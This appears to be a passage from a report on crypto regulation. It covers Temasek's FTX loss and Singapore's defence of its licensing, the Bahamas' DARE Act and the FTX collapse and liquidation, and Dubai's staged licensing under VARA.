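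The government also had a financial link to the crypto failures through Temasek, a state-owned investment company that bought shares in FTX between October 2021 and January 2022. Temasek paid US$210 million for about 1 percent of the international exchange and US$65 million for about 1.5 percent of the American one, according to its *FTX Statement and FAQs* (2022). After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Temasek wrote off the full US$275 million, which was 0.09 percent of its portfolio.

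Temasek investigated FTX for about eight months before investing. It read audited accounts that showed a profit, hired outside lawyers in the main jurisdictions and paid particular attention to licences and money-laundering controls. It also asked how FTX was separated from Alameda, a trading firm that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned. The contractually binding confirmations it received gave it grounds to sue if they were false, but did not show where customers' money was.

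Temasek argued that the deeper checks made before buying a large or controlling stake were neither feasible nor normal for a stake as small as its own, and that a few people can hide a fraud from an outside investor. This is a reasonable defence of its staff, but it weakens the hopeful theory of competition between regulators, because Winter's mechanism depends on investors who can tell a well-run company from a badly run one. Few crypto investors had more resources to do this than Temasek, and it had looked closely at FTX's licences.

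Wong told Parliament that Temasek's investment in FTX had caused "reputational damage" as well as a financial loss. The South China Morning Post treated this as rare government criticism of Temasek (Lim, *Temasek suffered reputational damage over FTX losses, conducting internal review*). An internal review by a team independent of the investment team then found no misconduct. The investment team and senior management still accepted collective responsibility and a pay cut, according to The Asian Banker. Temasek announced this in May 2023 but did not disclose the size of the cuts (The Block, *Temasek cuts salary of staff responsible for its failed FTX investment*, 2023).

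Several MPs asked whether the government should restrict such investments, and one asked whether it had shared its proposals on crypto risk with the state's own investors. Wong replied that the government sets overall limits on risk but does not exclude particular assets. Temasek added that it had bought part of an exchange and owned no cryptocurrency directly. This was accurate but awkward, because Singapore had been warning the public about crypto since 2017.

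### Whether "unlicensed" was a good enough answer

Menon gave the authority's main defence at a press conference on 19 July 2022, before Hodlnaut and FTX failed. He said that the "so-called 'Singapore-based' crypto firms" in the news had little to do with crypto regulation in Singapore. Terraform had never applied for a licence or an exemption. Three Arrows had operated under fund-management rules, not the Payment Services Act, and had stopped managing funds in Singapore before the problems that made it insolvent. Vauld's application was pending.

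These statements about licences are correct as far as the record shows, but the defence is strongest for Terraform, over which MAS had no authority. It is weaker for Three Arrows and Hodlnaut. Three Arrows had been on MAS's register for almost nine years, and had taken back part of the fund's management in February 2022, months before it failed. Asia Financial described Menon's remarks as a response to reports that regulators had missed the fund's failings even though the fund had been under investigation for a year. Hodlnaut, which froze withdrawals three weeks after the press conference, had come close to receiving a licence.

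MAS used the same argument after FTX failed. It said it could not have ring-fenced customers' assets at FTX because the exchange was offshore and unlicensed. It had left FTX off the Investor Alert List, it said, because there was no evidence that FTX had solicited Singapore users. Yet the exchange was widely popular in the city, according to Blockworks' *Singapore Central Bank Defends Red-Flagging Binance, Not FTX*. Customers who checked the list in 2022 would have found a warning about Binance but not FTX. MAS replied that it could not name every offshore exchange, and that it published a full directory of the firms it regulated. That is a fair answer, although it relies on customers knowing to check the directory as well as the alert list.

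A licence would not have kept customers' money safe, though the lack of one explains why MAS did not supervise a firm that failed. In its statement on FTX, MAS said that even licensed exchanges were then regulated only for money-laundering risks. FTX had also bought Quoine, a local company that ran an exchange in Singapore, and Quoine froze withdrawals and entered the American bankruptcy with its parent.

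There is no direct measure of how the failures affected Singapore's reputation, and the available evidence is mixed. Singapore's banks had hardly any exposure to crypto, so the losses did not cause a domestic financial crisis. Firms continued to apply for licences, with the total rising from about 170 in July 2021 to nearly 300 in the later count, though part of the increase may come from a 2024 expansion of the services that needed a licence. The low approval rate may have made a Singapore licence more valuable to companies that wanted a respected regulator.

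The press was less willing to accept the distinction between licensed and unlicensed firms. South China Morning Post's *Singapore distances itself from troubled crypto firms as it plans tighter regulations* reported Menon's defence but still described the firms as based in the country, and The Edge Singapore put companies with links to the city at the centre of the year's crypto failures. Menon conceded in August 2022 that MAS appeared to be sending mixed signals, since it had said it wanted to attract leading crypto companies while warning the public against their main product. The distinction probably helped MAS with people who knew the law, such as bankers and other regulators. It helped much less with depositors abroad, who had seen a Singapore address as a reason to trust a firm.

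## The Bahamas and the collapse of FTX, 2020 to 2022

The Bahamas persuaded one of the world's largest crypto exchanges to make the country its home, which Malta had tried and failed to do. FTX moved its headquarters there from Hong Kong in September 2021. Fourteen months later, it was bankrupt and about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing. The Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges (DARE) Act, which had helped attract FTX, took effect on 14 December 2020 under the Official Gazette's *Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act, 2020 (Appointed Day) Notice, 2020* (2020). Peter Turnquest, then finance minister, hoped the act would expand the country's regulated financial sector and create opportunities for entrepreneurs, according to PAM Insight's *Bahamas introduces digital assets bill*.

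### What the DARE Act required

The Securities Commission of The Bahamas began work on the law in mid-2018 and compared the rules of 13 jurisdictions, according to its *DARE Bill 2023 Consultation Document* (2023). It chose a bespoke regime because it thought the limits of existing law were too uncertain. According to Chambers, the industry had asked for a regulatory sandbox instead, but the authorities did not accept the idea. The final public consultation, in October 2020, lasted one week.

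Only a company formed or registered under Bahamian law could register as a crypto business. It had to send the commission a business plan with financial projections, a list of its fees and information about its founders, owners, directors and officers. An exchange also had to submit its trading rules and its criteria for listing tokens. The commission had to be satisfied that the applicant was fit and proper (roughly, honest, competent and solvent) and had enough resources. *15 FAQs on the Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges (‘DARE’) Act, 2020* (Allen and McWeeney, 2021) adds that applicants had to show they could control risks such as fraud and meet capital requirements. But the act left the amount of capital to later regulations.

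The duties towards customers were just as general. The last consultation draft, the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Bill, 2020* (2020), required an exchange to have adequate systems for safeguarding investors' assets, and every registered business to have "effective arrangements" to protect them. A stricter law could have required separate wallets, a daily comparison between customers' balances and the tokens actually held, or an outside custodian. The commission calls its approach principles-based. Such an approach lets a regulator adapt to new products without waiting for parliament, but it also makes compliance depend heavily on how closely firms are supervised.

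The act did not specifically limit an exchange's power to pass customers' tokens to a third party, according to Chambers, though doing so without proper disclosure would have conflicted with the general duty to protect them. Some custody services also had to register under another law. On conflicts of interest, the draft required good corporate governance but had no section on an exchange whose owner also owned one of its largest traders, as FTX's did. The commission proposed standards for conflicts of interest and connected parties in 2023, after the collapse.

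The Securities Commission of The Bahamas had already listed the way exchanges and custodians held clients' tokens among the issues it planned to address in 2022, in its *Annual Report 2021* (2022). The same report announced a bill that would let the commission freeze assets and compel firms to produce evidence. Parliament passed amendments that expanded the commission's powers in May 2022, but it did not enact a detailed section on exchanges that hold customers' tokens until the *Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act, 2024* (2024).

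### The regulator's resources

In the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Annual Report 2022* (2023), executive director Christina Rolle wrote that effective regulation depends on a regulator's legal tools and its competence and willingness to use them. Her staff had many other businesses and funds to supervise. A slide in *Overview*, from a talk by Rolle (2021), listed 161 securities firms, 713 investment funds, 48 fund administrators and 340 financial and corporate service providers.

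The commission's accounts roughly indicate how many specialists it could afford. In 2022 it spent $3.15 million, or 21 percent of its operating expenses, on seizing FTX's assets and the resulting court proceedings, according to The Tribune, a Nassau newspaper. Its expenses therefore totaled about $15 million, of which less than $12 million went to everything else. FTX's planned headquarters in Nassau would have cost about five times that remainder.

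The commission also started its project to digitise its main processes only in May 2022, and its board approved an internal audit unit later that year. To find the shortfall in FTX's accounts, inspectors would have needed to compare a large trading database with wallets on several blockchains and bank accounts in several countries. A regulator of this size could perhaps have hired consultants to do this, but it would have needed a reason to order the check.

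Like Malta's regulator, the commission had a mandate both to supervise the industry and to help it grow. Its chairman wrote in the 2021 report that the commission would maintain a "Fintech Friendly" environment, and it planned a 2023 festival to promote the country to financial technology firms.

In 2022 the Bahamas was rated compliant or largely compliant with all 40 of FATF's recommendations, partly because of the May amendments. But FATF looks for money laundering and related crimes, so the threat of a grey listing gave the Bahamas no reason to check whether firms kept customer assets separate from their own.

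### Why FTX left Hong Kong

FTX had operated from Hong Kong for more than two years and was looking for a new home as the Chinese government cracked down on crypto, according to Fortune. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also complained that Hong Kong's long pandemic quarantines made business travel difficult. Yesha Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, told Fortune that Bankman-Fried wanted legal clarity, and that the Bahamas would allow highly leveraged derivatives that FTX could not have offered in the United States. These contracts let a customer bet on a token's price with far more money than the customer has deposited.

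The Bahamian attorney general, Pinder (2022), rejected the suggestion that FTX had come to avoid scrutiny. He argued in *National Address on Behalf of The Government of The Bahamas* that many countries had no crypto law at all, so a firm that wanted no regulator could have gone to one of them. This is true, but it does not show that FTX wanted close scrutiny. FTX was raising money from investors such as Temasek, which paid particular attention to its licences, so an unregulated home would have been a commercial disadvantage. A firm in that position would want a licence that looked respectable but did not require it to change its business model.

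FTX set up its local company, FTX Digital Markets, on 22 July 2021, according to the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *SCB Issues Statement on Transfer Motion* (2022). In September, the commission approved its licence. Pinder said the approval followed many months of engagement, so the vetting may have started before the company existed. Even so, FTX had its licence within a year of the DARE Act taking effect, while Malta and Singapore each took considerably longer to license their first exchanges.

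Taxes were also low. A crypto business paid a licence fee of $2,500 from July 2022, plus 2.5 percent of its domestic turnover. Chambers notes some doubt about what counted as domestic, which a later bill proposed to resolve by excluding turnover from foreign clients. Nearly all of FTX's clients were foreign.

### What FTX brought to Nassau

FTX hired and trained Bahamian staff and sponsored charities and community projects. Reuters later found that FTX, its senior executives and Bankman-Fried's parents had bought at least 19 properties worth nearly $121 million in two years. In April 2022 Philip Davis, the prime minister, joined Bankman-Fried at the groundbreaking ceremony for FTX's $60 million headquarters, but construction never began.

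Davis had called FTX's move "proof that we are headed in the right direction", according to CoinGeek's *Bahamas shores up digital asset loopholes with DARE Act*. The DARE Act dated from the administration of Hubert Minnis, so both main parties had a stake in its success. FTX's presence also attracted competitors. OKX, another large exchange, opened an office in Nassau in November 2022, and the head of its local business said the act had been a key factor.

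Some of the spending that impressed the country probably came from FTX's customers. A US appeals court later found that Bankman-Fried had spent their money on real estate, among other things. This went further than the race to the bottom that Cary feared, because outsiders directly paid for part of the host state's gain.

### How customers' money reached Alameda

Bankman-Fried also owned Alameda Research, the trading firm that Temasek had asked about. According to evidence at his trial in 2023, FTX customers' money reached Alameda in two main ways. First, FTX had trouble opening a bank account in its early days, so customers deposited dollars by wiring them to accounts that Alameda controlled. FTX credited the customers in its database, but Alameda kept the dollars and spent many of them.

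The other route was through FTX's software. Ordinary customers who borrowed on FTX had to post collateral, and the system automatically sold their holdings if the collateral became too small. From 2019, FTX's code allowed Alameda to run a negative balance and exempted it from these sales. Gary Wang, FTX's technology chief, testified that Alameda's credit limit eventually reached $65 billion.

Suppose Alameda had $100 million in its account and withdrew $300 million in tokens. FTX's database would show a balance of minus $200 million, and that $200 million would have come from other customers' deposits. Those customers would still see their full balances, and FTX could pay withdrawals out of the remaining deposits as long as only a few customers withdrew at once.

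Alameda's borrowing became much more dangerous in the summer of 2022, when lenders across the industry asked for their money back after Terraform's tokens collapsed in May. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay its lenders with FTX customers' money, and that she prepared misleading balance sheets to hide this from the lenders.

The DARE Act did not create a loophole for any of this. The commission said that moving clients' assets to Alameda would have been potentially unlawful and done without the clients' consent, according to The Block's *Bahamas securities regulator freezes FTX assets* (2022). Alameda's special treatment also began in 2019, two years before FTX had a Bahamian licence. But much of the damage occurred in 2022, when the commission was supervising the Bahamian unit.

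### The run on FTX

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of a leaked Alameda balance sheet. It showed $14.6 billion in assets, and the largest items were holdings of FTT. FTX had created this token, which gave users a discount on trading fees. Alameda's financial strength therefore depended on the price of its sister company's token, which few outsiders would buy if FTX was in trouble.

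Binance announced on 6 November that it would sell its large holding of FTT, and customers rushed to withdraw from FTX. Bankman-Fried told his staff on 8 November that customers had withdrawn about $6 billion in 72 hours, Reuters reported. Pinder's figure of hundreds of millions of dollars is far too low. An exchange that held all of its customers' tokens could have paid out even $6 billion, but FTX stopped processing withdrawals on 8 November.

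Binance signed a non-binding agreement to buy FTX on 8 November and pulled out the next day. Ryan Salame, one of the heads of FTX's Bahamian unit, told the Securities Commission on 9 November that customers' assets had gone to Alameda, according to the commission's later court filings. The commission therefore learned of the transfers from an executive during a run on the exchange, rather than from an inspection.

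The Securities Commission of The Bahamas then acted quickly, freezing the assets of FTX Digital Markets and related parties on 10 November 2022 and suspending the company's registration. At the commission's request, the Supreme Court appointed a Bahamian lawyer, Brian Simms, as provisional liquidator to take control from the directors (Mondo Visione, *Securities Commission Of The Bahamas Freezes Assets Of FTX*, 2022). The commission called the freeze "the prudent course of action" in a statement quoted in *FTX's assets are frozen in its home country after a stunning collapse* (Beyoud, 2022).

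FTX nevertheless reopened withdrawals that day for customers in the Bahamas, while millions of foreign customers still could not withdraw. It claimed that local regulators required the reopening. In *Securities Commission Addresses FTX Statement on Bahamian Withdrawals* (2022), the Securities Commission of The Bahamas denied having ordered, authorised or suggested this and warned that courts might reverse the payments. Fortune called the discrepancy between the two accounts unresolved. John Ray, the restructuring specialist who replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive, later told Congress that about 1,500 people had withdrawn around $100 million in this way.

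### Two countries claim the remains

On 11 November FTX Trading, the Antiguan company behind the international exchange, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware along with more than a hundred affiliates. Chapter 11 halts creditors' claims while a company reorganises or sells its assets. FTX Digital Markets was not part of the filing. That night unknown thieves began taking tokens from FTX's wallets, and the US estate later put the loss at about $415 million.

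The next day the Securities Commission, acting under an order of the Bahamian Supreme Court, had the digital assets of FTX Digital Markets moved to a wallet it controlled. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas (2022) announced the transfer five days later and called it urgent and necessary to protect clients and creditors. An official statement reposted by Political Bahamas mentions cyberattacks and employees' restricted access to the company's servers. It also says that some of the information came from Bankman-Fried, who was not a neutral source by then.

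Ray's side told the US court that the seizure violated American bankruptcy law. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas replied that it did not understand FTX Digital Markets to be part of the US case, according to Investment International's *Bahamas regulator 'urgently assumes control' of FTX digital assets*. The commission had a court order and could hardly leave tokens in wallets that thieves were emptying, but the wallets also held property that the US companies might own. The commission itself described the assets as "potentially commingled".

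The argument soon became personal. Pinder suggested that the prospect of multimillion-dollar fees was driving the American lawyers' strategy, and the commission accused Ray of making statements to get headlines. The commission and the US estate also disagreed about the value of the seized tokens. The commission valued them at more than $3.5 billion when it moved them, while the estate said they were worth $296 million, and only if all the FTT among them could be sold at the market price.

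The underlying legal question was which FTX company the international customers belonged to. FTX had changed its terms of service in May 2022, and the Bahamian liquidators argued that these customers had since become customers of FTX Digital Markets. On that view, a Bahamian court should decide who owned the deposits and distribute the money. Ray's team regarded the Bahamian unit as a local company of little substance, with no claim to the exchange or its customers.

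The two sides agreed to cooperate in January 2023, but by March they were fighting in court over who owned the assets. They settled in December 2023, agreeing to pool the assets and align payouts so that an international customer could claim through either country's process and receive the same share. Courts in both countries approved the deal in early 2024. Because FTX was based in the Bahamas, customers had to deal with a second court and a second set of professionals, and coordinating the two cases took more than a year.

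### How customers fared in other FTX companies

FTX had acquired licensed companies in several jurisdictions. They all belonged to the same group and faced the main exchange's failure in the same week, so comparing how their customers fared gives a rough test of each jurisdiction's rules.

| FTX company | Rules on customers' assets | What happened to customers |
|---|---|---|
| FTX Japan | Segregation required by Japanese crypto law, with most tokens kept offline | Withdrawals resumed in February 2023 |
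| FTX EU, Cyprus | EU investment law required firms to keep clients' money apart | A site for withdrawal requests opened in March 2023, but payments continued in 2025 |
| LedgerX, US derivatives | Segregation under federal derivatives law | Stayed solvent and outside the bankruptcy |
| FTX US | Mostly state licences for money transmission | Payments from 2025, reaching 100 percent of claims in March 2026 |
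| FTX.com, including FTX Digital Markets | General duty in the Bahamas to protect clients' assets | Payments from 2025, reaching 96 percent of claims in March 2026 |

Japan is the clearest case. On 10 November 2022, the day of the Bahamian freeze, its regulator ordered FTX Japan to suspend business and keep its assets in the country. FTX Japan entered the US bankruptcy, but its lawyers concluded that under Japanese law customers' deposits were not part of the company's estate. Customers could withdraw again about three months after the collapse. Quoine, the Singapore company that froze withdrawals, had belonged to the same crypto group as FTX Japan before FTX bought both, but no rule required it to keep customers' assets separate from its own.

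The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, supervised LedgerX, an exchange and clearing house for crypto derivatives. Rostin Behnam, then the agency's chairman, told the Senate in December 2022 that LedgerX had kept customers' property separate and remained solvent. The US estate sold it as a working business for about $50 million in 2023.

The results in Cyprus were more mixed. Its regulator suspended FTX EU's licence in November 2022, and customers could ask for their money back from March 2023. But the crypto exchange Backpack, which later took over the company, was still returning money to former customers in 2025. Keeping customers' money separate from the company's can preserve it, but repayment can still be slow because somebody has to run the company, check the claims and get permission to pay.

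The comparison has limits. FTX had bought these businesses, and they were much smaller than FTX.com, so Bankman-Fried may have found it easier to leave them alone than to take their money. Japan's law was also only part of the protection, because the inspections and suspensions of 2018 had given FTX Japan's managers reason to take the segregation rule seriously.

FTX US is the most useful comparison for judging how far the Bahamas in particular was to blame. Ray's team found a shortfall there too, though a much smaller one, and its customers waited about as long for payment as those of FTX.com. Being in the United States did not protect them, because the company's licence had no effective segregation rule. LedgerX had the same owner and was also in the United States, but a regulator checked that it obeyed a specific rule.

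### Did light rules cause the loss?

Davis told parliament that the Bahamas did not have sole oversight of FTX, and that his government had found no deficiencies in its rules that, if fixed, could have prevented the collapse. Pinder added that the country regulated only one of more than 100 FTX companies, FTX Digital Markets, and did not regulate Alameda. He credited the DARE Act with allowing the commission to act faster than any other regulator in the world. In the commission's 2022 report, its chairman presented the collapse as proof of the commission's foresight.

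The Securities Commission of The Bahamas could inspect FTX Digital Markets, but the most important evidence was in the code of the global exchange, in Alameda's accounts and in American banks. Even a demanding local inspector might have seen only an intercompany balance and been given a false explanation for it. Bankman-Fried lied to customers, investors and regulators, and he would probably have lied to the inspector too.

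Davis's statement about deficiencies is much weaker. The commission had put custody on its list of planned reforms before the collapse, and began reviewing the whole act in April 2022 because of failures elsewhere in the industry. Its 2023 bill required custodians to maintain procedures for keeping clients' assets safe and accessible. The government probably wouldn't have added those rules if it thought the old ones had been sufficient. One Bahamian crypto entrepreneur told Fortune that Davis had spent a year presenting FTX as his biggest accomplishment and had to be careful about what he said afterwards.

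Quick action by regulators also gives only limited protection. The Bahamian commission did well to freeze accounts on 10 November, within a day of Salame's disclosure, perhaps using powers that parliament had strengthened six months earlier, but most of the missing money had been gone for months. Japan acted on the same day, and its customers benefited more because their assets were still there to protect.

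Michael Pintard, the opposition leader, asked whether politicians had received donations from FTX or held accounts there, and on what basis the government had welcomed it. Fortune reported these as open questions, and Pintard's office later denied that he had accused the government of failing to do due diligence. He continued to praise the commission. His party had been in power when parliament passed the DARE Act, so he had reason to criticise how Davis had handled FTX without criticising the law.

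Many better-resourced people missed the fraud. Temasek spent eight months examining FTX before investing, and well-known American venture capital firms also invested. FTX.com's auditor, Prager Metis, approved its accounts. The SEC later accused the firm of failing to understand the risk posed by FTX's relationship with Alameda, and the firm paid to settle the case. Bankman-Fried testified before Congress and met senior US regulators while he was taking customers' money. In 2022, a senior State Department official praised the Bahamas for "pioneering responsible cryptocurrency regulation", as Pinder reminded his listeners.

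These failures make it less likely that a typical regulator would have caught Bankman-Fried, but they only partly excuse the commission, because it had inspection powers that most of the others lacked. The draft of the DARE Act required registered firms to accept on-site examinations and provide any information the commission required. Investors depended on what FTX chose to show them, and American agencies had limited authority over an exchange that officially refused American customers.

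The Bahamas probably did not cause the fraud, but it seems to have done little to obstruct it. Bankman-Fried began the fraud elsewhere, and if the Bahamas had refused him, he could have looked for another country. By 2022, FTX had also obtained a licence in Dubai. A rule requiring the exchange to prove every month that it held its customers' tokens would have forced him to forge more records, repay the money or leave. Any of these might have exposed the shortfall while it was smaller. But the commission probably could not have enforced such a rule on less than $12 million a year, so a better statute alone might not have been enough.

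### Convictions and repayments

Bahamian police arrested Bankman-Fried on 12 December 2022 at the request of the United States, and he arrived in New York nine days later. A jury convicted him in November 2023 on two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*. The forfeiture matched the losses the judge had found, about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (WCBI's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction*).

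Ellison, Wang and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried. Salame pleaded guilty to campaign finance and money transmission offences and received seven and a half years in prison.

Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that the trial judge should have let him present evidence that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone. The court rejected this argument on 12 June 2026. It held that customers were victims of fraud as soon as he transferred their money to Alameda, even if he meant to return it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reported that he had applied for a presidential pardon the same week, although President Trump had already publicly rejected the idea. On 10 September he asked the Supreme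 Court to take the case, and the government had until 16 November to respond (EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026)). Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* notes that he also challenges the forfeiture as an unconstitutional fine.

FTX's customers have recovered more than almost anyone expected in 2022. Payments began in February 2025 with about $1.2 billion, mainly for people with claims under $50,000, according to Bitcoinist's *Fourth Payout* (2026). Larger creditors received their first payments that May. FTX (2026) announced that a distribution of about $2.2 billion in March 2026 brought FTX.com customers to 96 percent of their claims and American customers to 100 percent. In May 2026 the estate asked the court to let it cut its reserve for disputed claims from $2.4 billion to $1.8 billion, which would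 free more money for creditors (FTX). After a further $900 million was paid at the end of July, both groups of customers had received 105 percent of their claims and small claimants 120 percent, according to figures from FTX.

FTX could not pay its customers in November 2022, although Bankman-Fried's supporters take these percentages as evidence that the money was always there. Much of the later recovery came from investments that happened to do well, including a stake in Anthropic, the AI developer, which Bankman-Fried's companies had bought for $500 million and the estate sold for about $1.3 billion. If those investments had fallen in value, customers would have borne the loss.

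The percentages also depend on how the court valued the claims. It converted each customer's tokens into dollars at their prices on the day of the bankruptcy filing, near the bottom of the market, when a bitcoin was worth about $16,900. Someone with one bitcoin on FTX.com had therefore received roughly $17,700 by August 2026. A bitcoin already cost more than $90,000 when the first payments went out in February 2025.

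## Dubai creates a dedicated crypto regulator, 2022 to 2026

Dubai, one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), came late to the competition for crypto firms. Its crypto law took effect on 11 March 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dubai Virtual Assets Law including establishment of Dubai Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority*. That was more than three years after Malta's law and fifteen months after the Bahamas' DARE Act. Dubai created a new regulator, the Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority (VARA), that supervises only crypto, whereas Malta, Singapore and the Bahamas had each added crypto to the work of an existing regulator.

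Dan Johnson, VARA's general manager, defends this choice in an interview with Mathew (2026), *Why Dubai created VARA, a purpose‑built regulator for virtual assets*. He argues that older rules assumed conventional middlemen and did not suit firms that combine trading, custody and token sales across borders. He also argues that a single authority for rules, licences, supervision and enforcement gives firms more clarity. The drawback is that VARA depends on one industry. If crypto firms left Dubai, it would have little to do and would lose the fees that the law makes one of its sources of income.

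### A regulator with orders to recruit

Dubai's *Law No. (4) of 2022 Regulating Virtual Assets* gives VARA five objectives. The first is to promote Dubai as an international hub for virtual assets, the third is to encourage companies to base themselves there, and the fourth concerns rules to protect investors. The order may mean little, but the law states the aim of recruiting firms more bluntly than the Maltese act did.

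The law requires a permit for running a trading platform, exchanging tokens for money or other tokens, transferring or holding tokens for customers, and offering new ones. It applies everywhere in Dubai except the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a business district with its own courts and financial regulator. To get a permit, a firm must set up a business in Dubai, which gives VARA an office to inspect and brings the city rent and jobs.

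VARA's inspectors can enter licensed firms and read their records. VARA can fine a firm, suspend its permit for up to six months or revoke it. The law contains no prison sentences, unlike Malta's and Bermuda's. VARA may not own tokens, and its employees must disclose any that they or their families hold.

### Four stages to a full licence

A firm obtained a full licence in four stages, according to *Binance Receives Full Operational Approval for Crypto Services in Dubai* (Sikder, 2024). It first received a provisional permit, which a VARA official described to Bloomberg as an "approval of concept" that took account of the firm's licences elsewhere. It then received a "minimum viable product" (MVP) licence, named after the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that customers can use. In the preparatory part of this phase, VARA explains, the firm met the conditions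 for opening, including having a UAE bank account for clients' money. It could then move to an operational MVP licence and serve a restricted group of clients, and finally to a full licence, which could cover the general public.

Malta and Singapore let existing firms serve customers while the regulator examined their applications, but Dubai made them wait. A firm in Dubai could still announce each stage of approval as a licence, and few customers would know a provisional permit from a full one.

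The licence also seems to have overcome local banks' refusal to open accounts for crypto companies, which Malta's licence could not do. When Binance received its MVP licence in September 2022, it announced that it could now open a client money account with a domestic bank (VARA, *Binance Secures MVP Licence from Dubai's Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority*, 2022). That is the firm's own claim, but a regulator could hardly require a bank account if no bank would provide one.

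### FTX's licence without customers

On 15 March 2022, four days after the law took effect, FTX Europe (2022) announced that it had a licence to set up and run an exchange and clearing house in Dubai. Helal Saeed Almarri, the head of the government body that houses VARA, said the licence reflected a policy of "enabling only the most credible global players". Officials must have done most of their vetting before VARA legally existed.

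VARA says it approved FTX's MVP licence on 15 July, though FTX's lawyers later told a court it was 12 July. By then Alameda was repaying its lenders with FTX customers' money. In a statement carried by Unlock Blockchain, Almarri called FTX the first firm "to enter the operational phase" of the MVP programme. Al-Monitor (2022) reported that FTX had approval to operate in Dubai.

VARA revoked the approval on 10 November, the day the Bahamas froze FTX's assets. VARA's *FTX Exchange FZE* (2022), a notice issued on 22 November, describes the licence differently from Almarri's statement. According to the notice, FTX had been in a "readiness preparatory phase", without permission to start operating or take on clients, and had never opened the required bank account. Perhaps Almarri used "operational phase" loosely, for the whole MVP programme. Anyone who read his statement in July would still have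 thought FTX was about to open with the regulator's full confidence.

VARA concluded that FTX's Dubai company had "no client exposure", and FTX's own lawyers later supported this. In August 2023 they told the Delaware court that the company had never run an exchange or served investors in the UAE (Hoffman, 2023, *FTX asks court to exclude Dubai unit from U.S. bankruptcy*). The lawyers worked for the US estate and had no obvious reason to protect VARA's reputation. The company was solvent and held about $4.5 million, including $4 million in security that VARA had required. The court dismissed it from the bankruptcy (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, *Order confirming chapter 11 plan*).

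The phrase "no client exposure" applies only to that one company. About 4 percent of FTX's customers worldwide lived in the UAE, according to court filings cited in *Companies lured to ‘crypto hub’ Dubai have regrets thanks to FTX* (Bartenstein, 2022). Several hedge funds that had recently moved to the country kept all their clients' money on FTX and had to rush to withdraw it. They used the international exchange, over which VARA had no authority. It is impossible to say how many of them trusted FTX more because Dubai had praised it.

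### Good staging or lucky timing

The staged licence protected people. If VARA had given FTX a full licence in March 2022, the Dubai company could have been holding local customers' money in November. The bank account requirement delayed the company's opening, and VARA could have drawn on the $4 million deposit if the company had left debts.

However, the vetting failed. FTX said in July that it had passed VARA's "rigorous regulatory evaluation", and nothing suggests that VARA knew of the shortfall before it became public. Three Arrows Capital, the hedge fund that Singapore reprimanded, obtained a provisional permit in Dubai weeks before it collapsed. Bartenstein reports that some UAE officials privately worried that approvals had come too quickly, and VARA had yet to announce a chief executive when FTX failed. Officials removed FTX's licence details from VARA's website.

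Binance received its MVP licence in September 2022 and reached the operational stage in mid-2023, about nine months later. At that pace, FTX would have been ready to open around April 2023, though this is a rough comparison because VARA may have slowed down after FTX's collapse. If the run on FTX had come six months later, Dubai would probably have had some FTX clients, mainly professional and wealthy ones. Staged licensing would have limited the damage in either case, but the licensed company did no damage because FTX collapsed so early.

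### The rules of 2023

VARA published its full rules on 7 February 2023, three months after FTX's collapse, and they took effect immediately, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Dubai's VARA publishes Full Market Product Regulations* (2023). The law had been in force for almost a year by then, and VARA had already approved FTX and Binance without a complete rulebook.

VARA's *Virtual Assets and Related Activities Regulations 2023* let it order a firm to limit its exposure to related parties, the kind of risk Alameda posed to FTX. They also require companies that trade $250 million or more of their own tokens in a 30-day period to register. A firm licensed for an activity in Dubai must meet VARA's standards when it carries on that activity abroad, or the foreign standards if they are higher. Singapore at the time still let firms operate without a licence if they served only foreign customers.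 On paper, Dubai's rule makes it harder for a firm to use its licence to look respectable while treating foreign customers badly, but VARA would need to inspect business done in other countries to enforce it.

The regulations also give VARA "sole and absolute discretion" to waive or change its own rules. It can do this through a written instruction to a single firm, which the firm may not publicise without VARA's permission. This flexibility helps a regulator respond to new products, but an investor who reads the published rules cannot be sure that they apply in full to a particular exchange, which weakens the investor scrutiny that Ralph Winter counted on.

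VARA has since added stricter requirements. Exchanges that offer margin trading (trading with borrowed money) need real-time monitoring, established procedures for selling a customer's collateral, and insurance or a reserve fund, according to Clyde & Co's *A UAE virtual assets update* (2026). They must also ask VARA before materially changing their trading systems or risk models. A rule like this would have obliged Bankman-Fried to disclose Alameda's exemption from collateral sales at FTX or break the rule. He might well have broken it, but an inspector would then have had a specific violation to look for.

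Licensed firms also submit reports on whether they hold the tokens they owe customers. VARA reviewed all the reports from 2025 and, on 6 October 2026, issued guidance on how independent auditors should check these reserves. The guidance called for a consistent and sufficiently detailed approach, which suggests some of the reports had fallen short. Binance's promise to cover its losses from the theft about three weeks later depended on such reserves.

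### Binance gets its licences

Binance announced its first Dubai licence in March 2022. The licence was provisional and allowed limited products for pre-qualified investors and professional financial firms, according to Dubai Media Office's *Binance Awarded Specialist License by Dubai’s Virtual Asset Regulatory Authority*. Zhao made the city his home. By November 2022 more than 500 Binance employees had settled in the UAE, a much larger presence than the two small companies the firm had kept in Malta. Binance still declined to disclose its full corporate structure.

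VARA issued the full licence on 15 April 2024, according to its public register entry *Binance FZE*. The licence covers an exchange with derivatives, brokerage, lending and investment management, and lets the Dubai company serve the general public. The process took just over two years, during which Zhao pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and resigned as chief executive.

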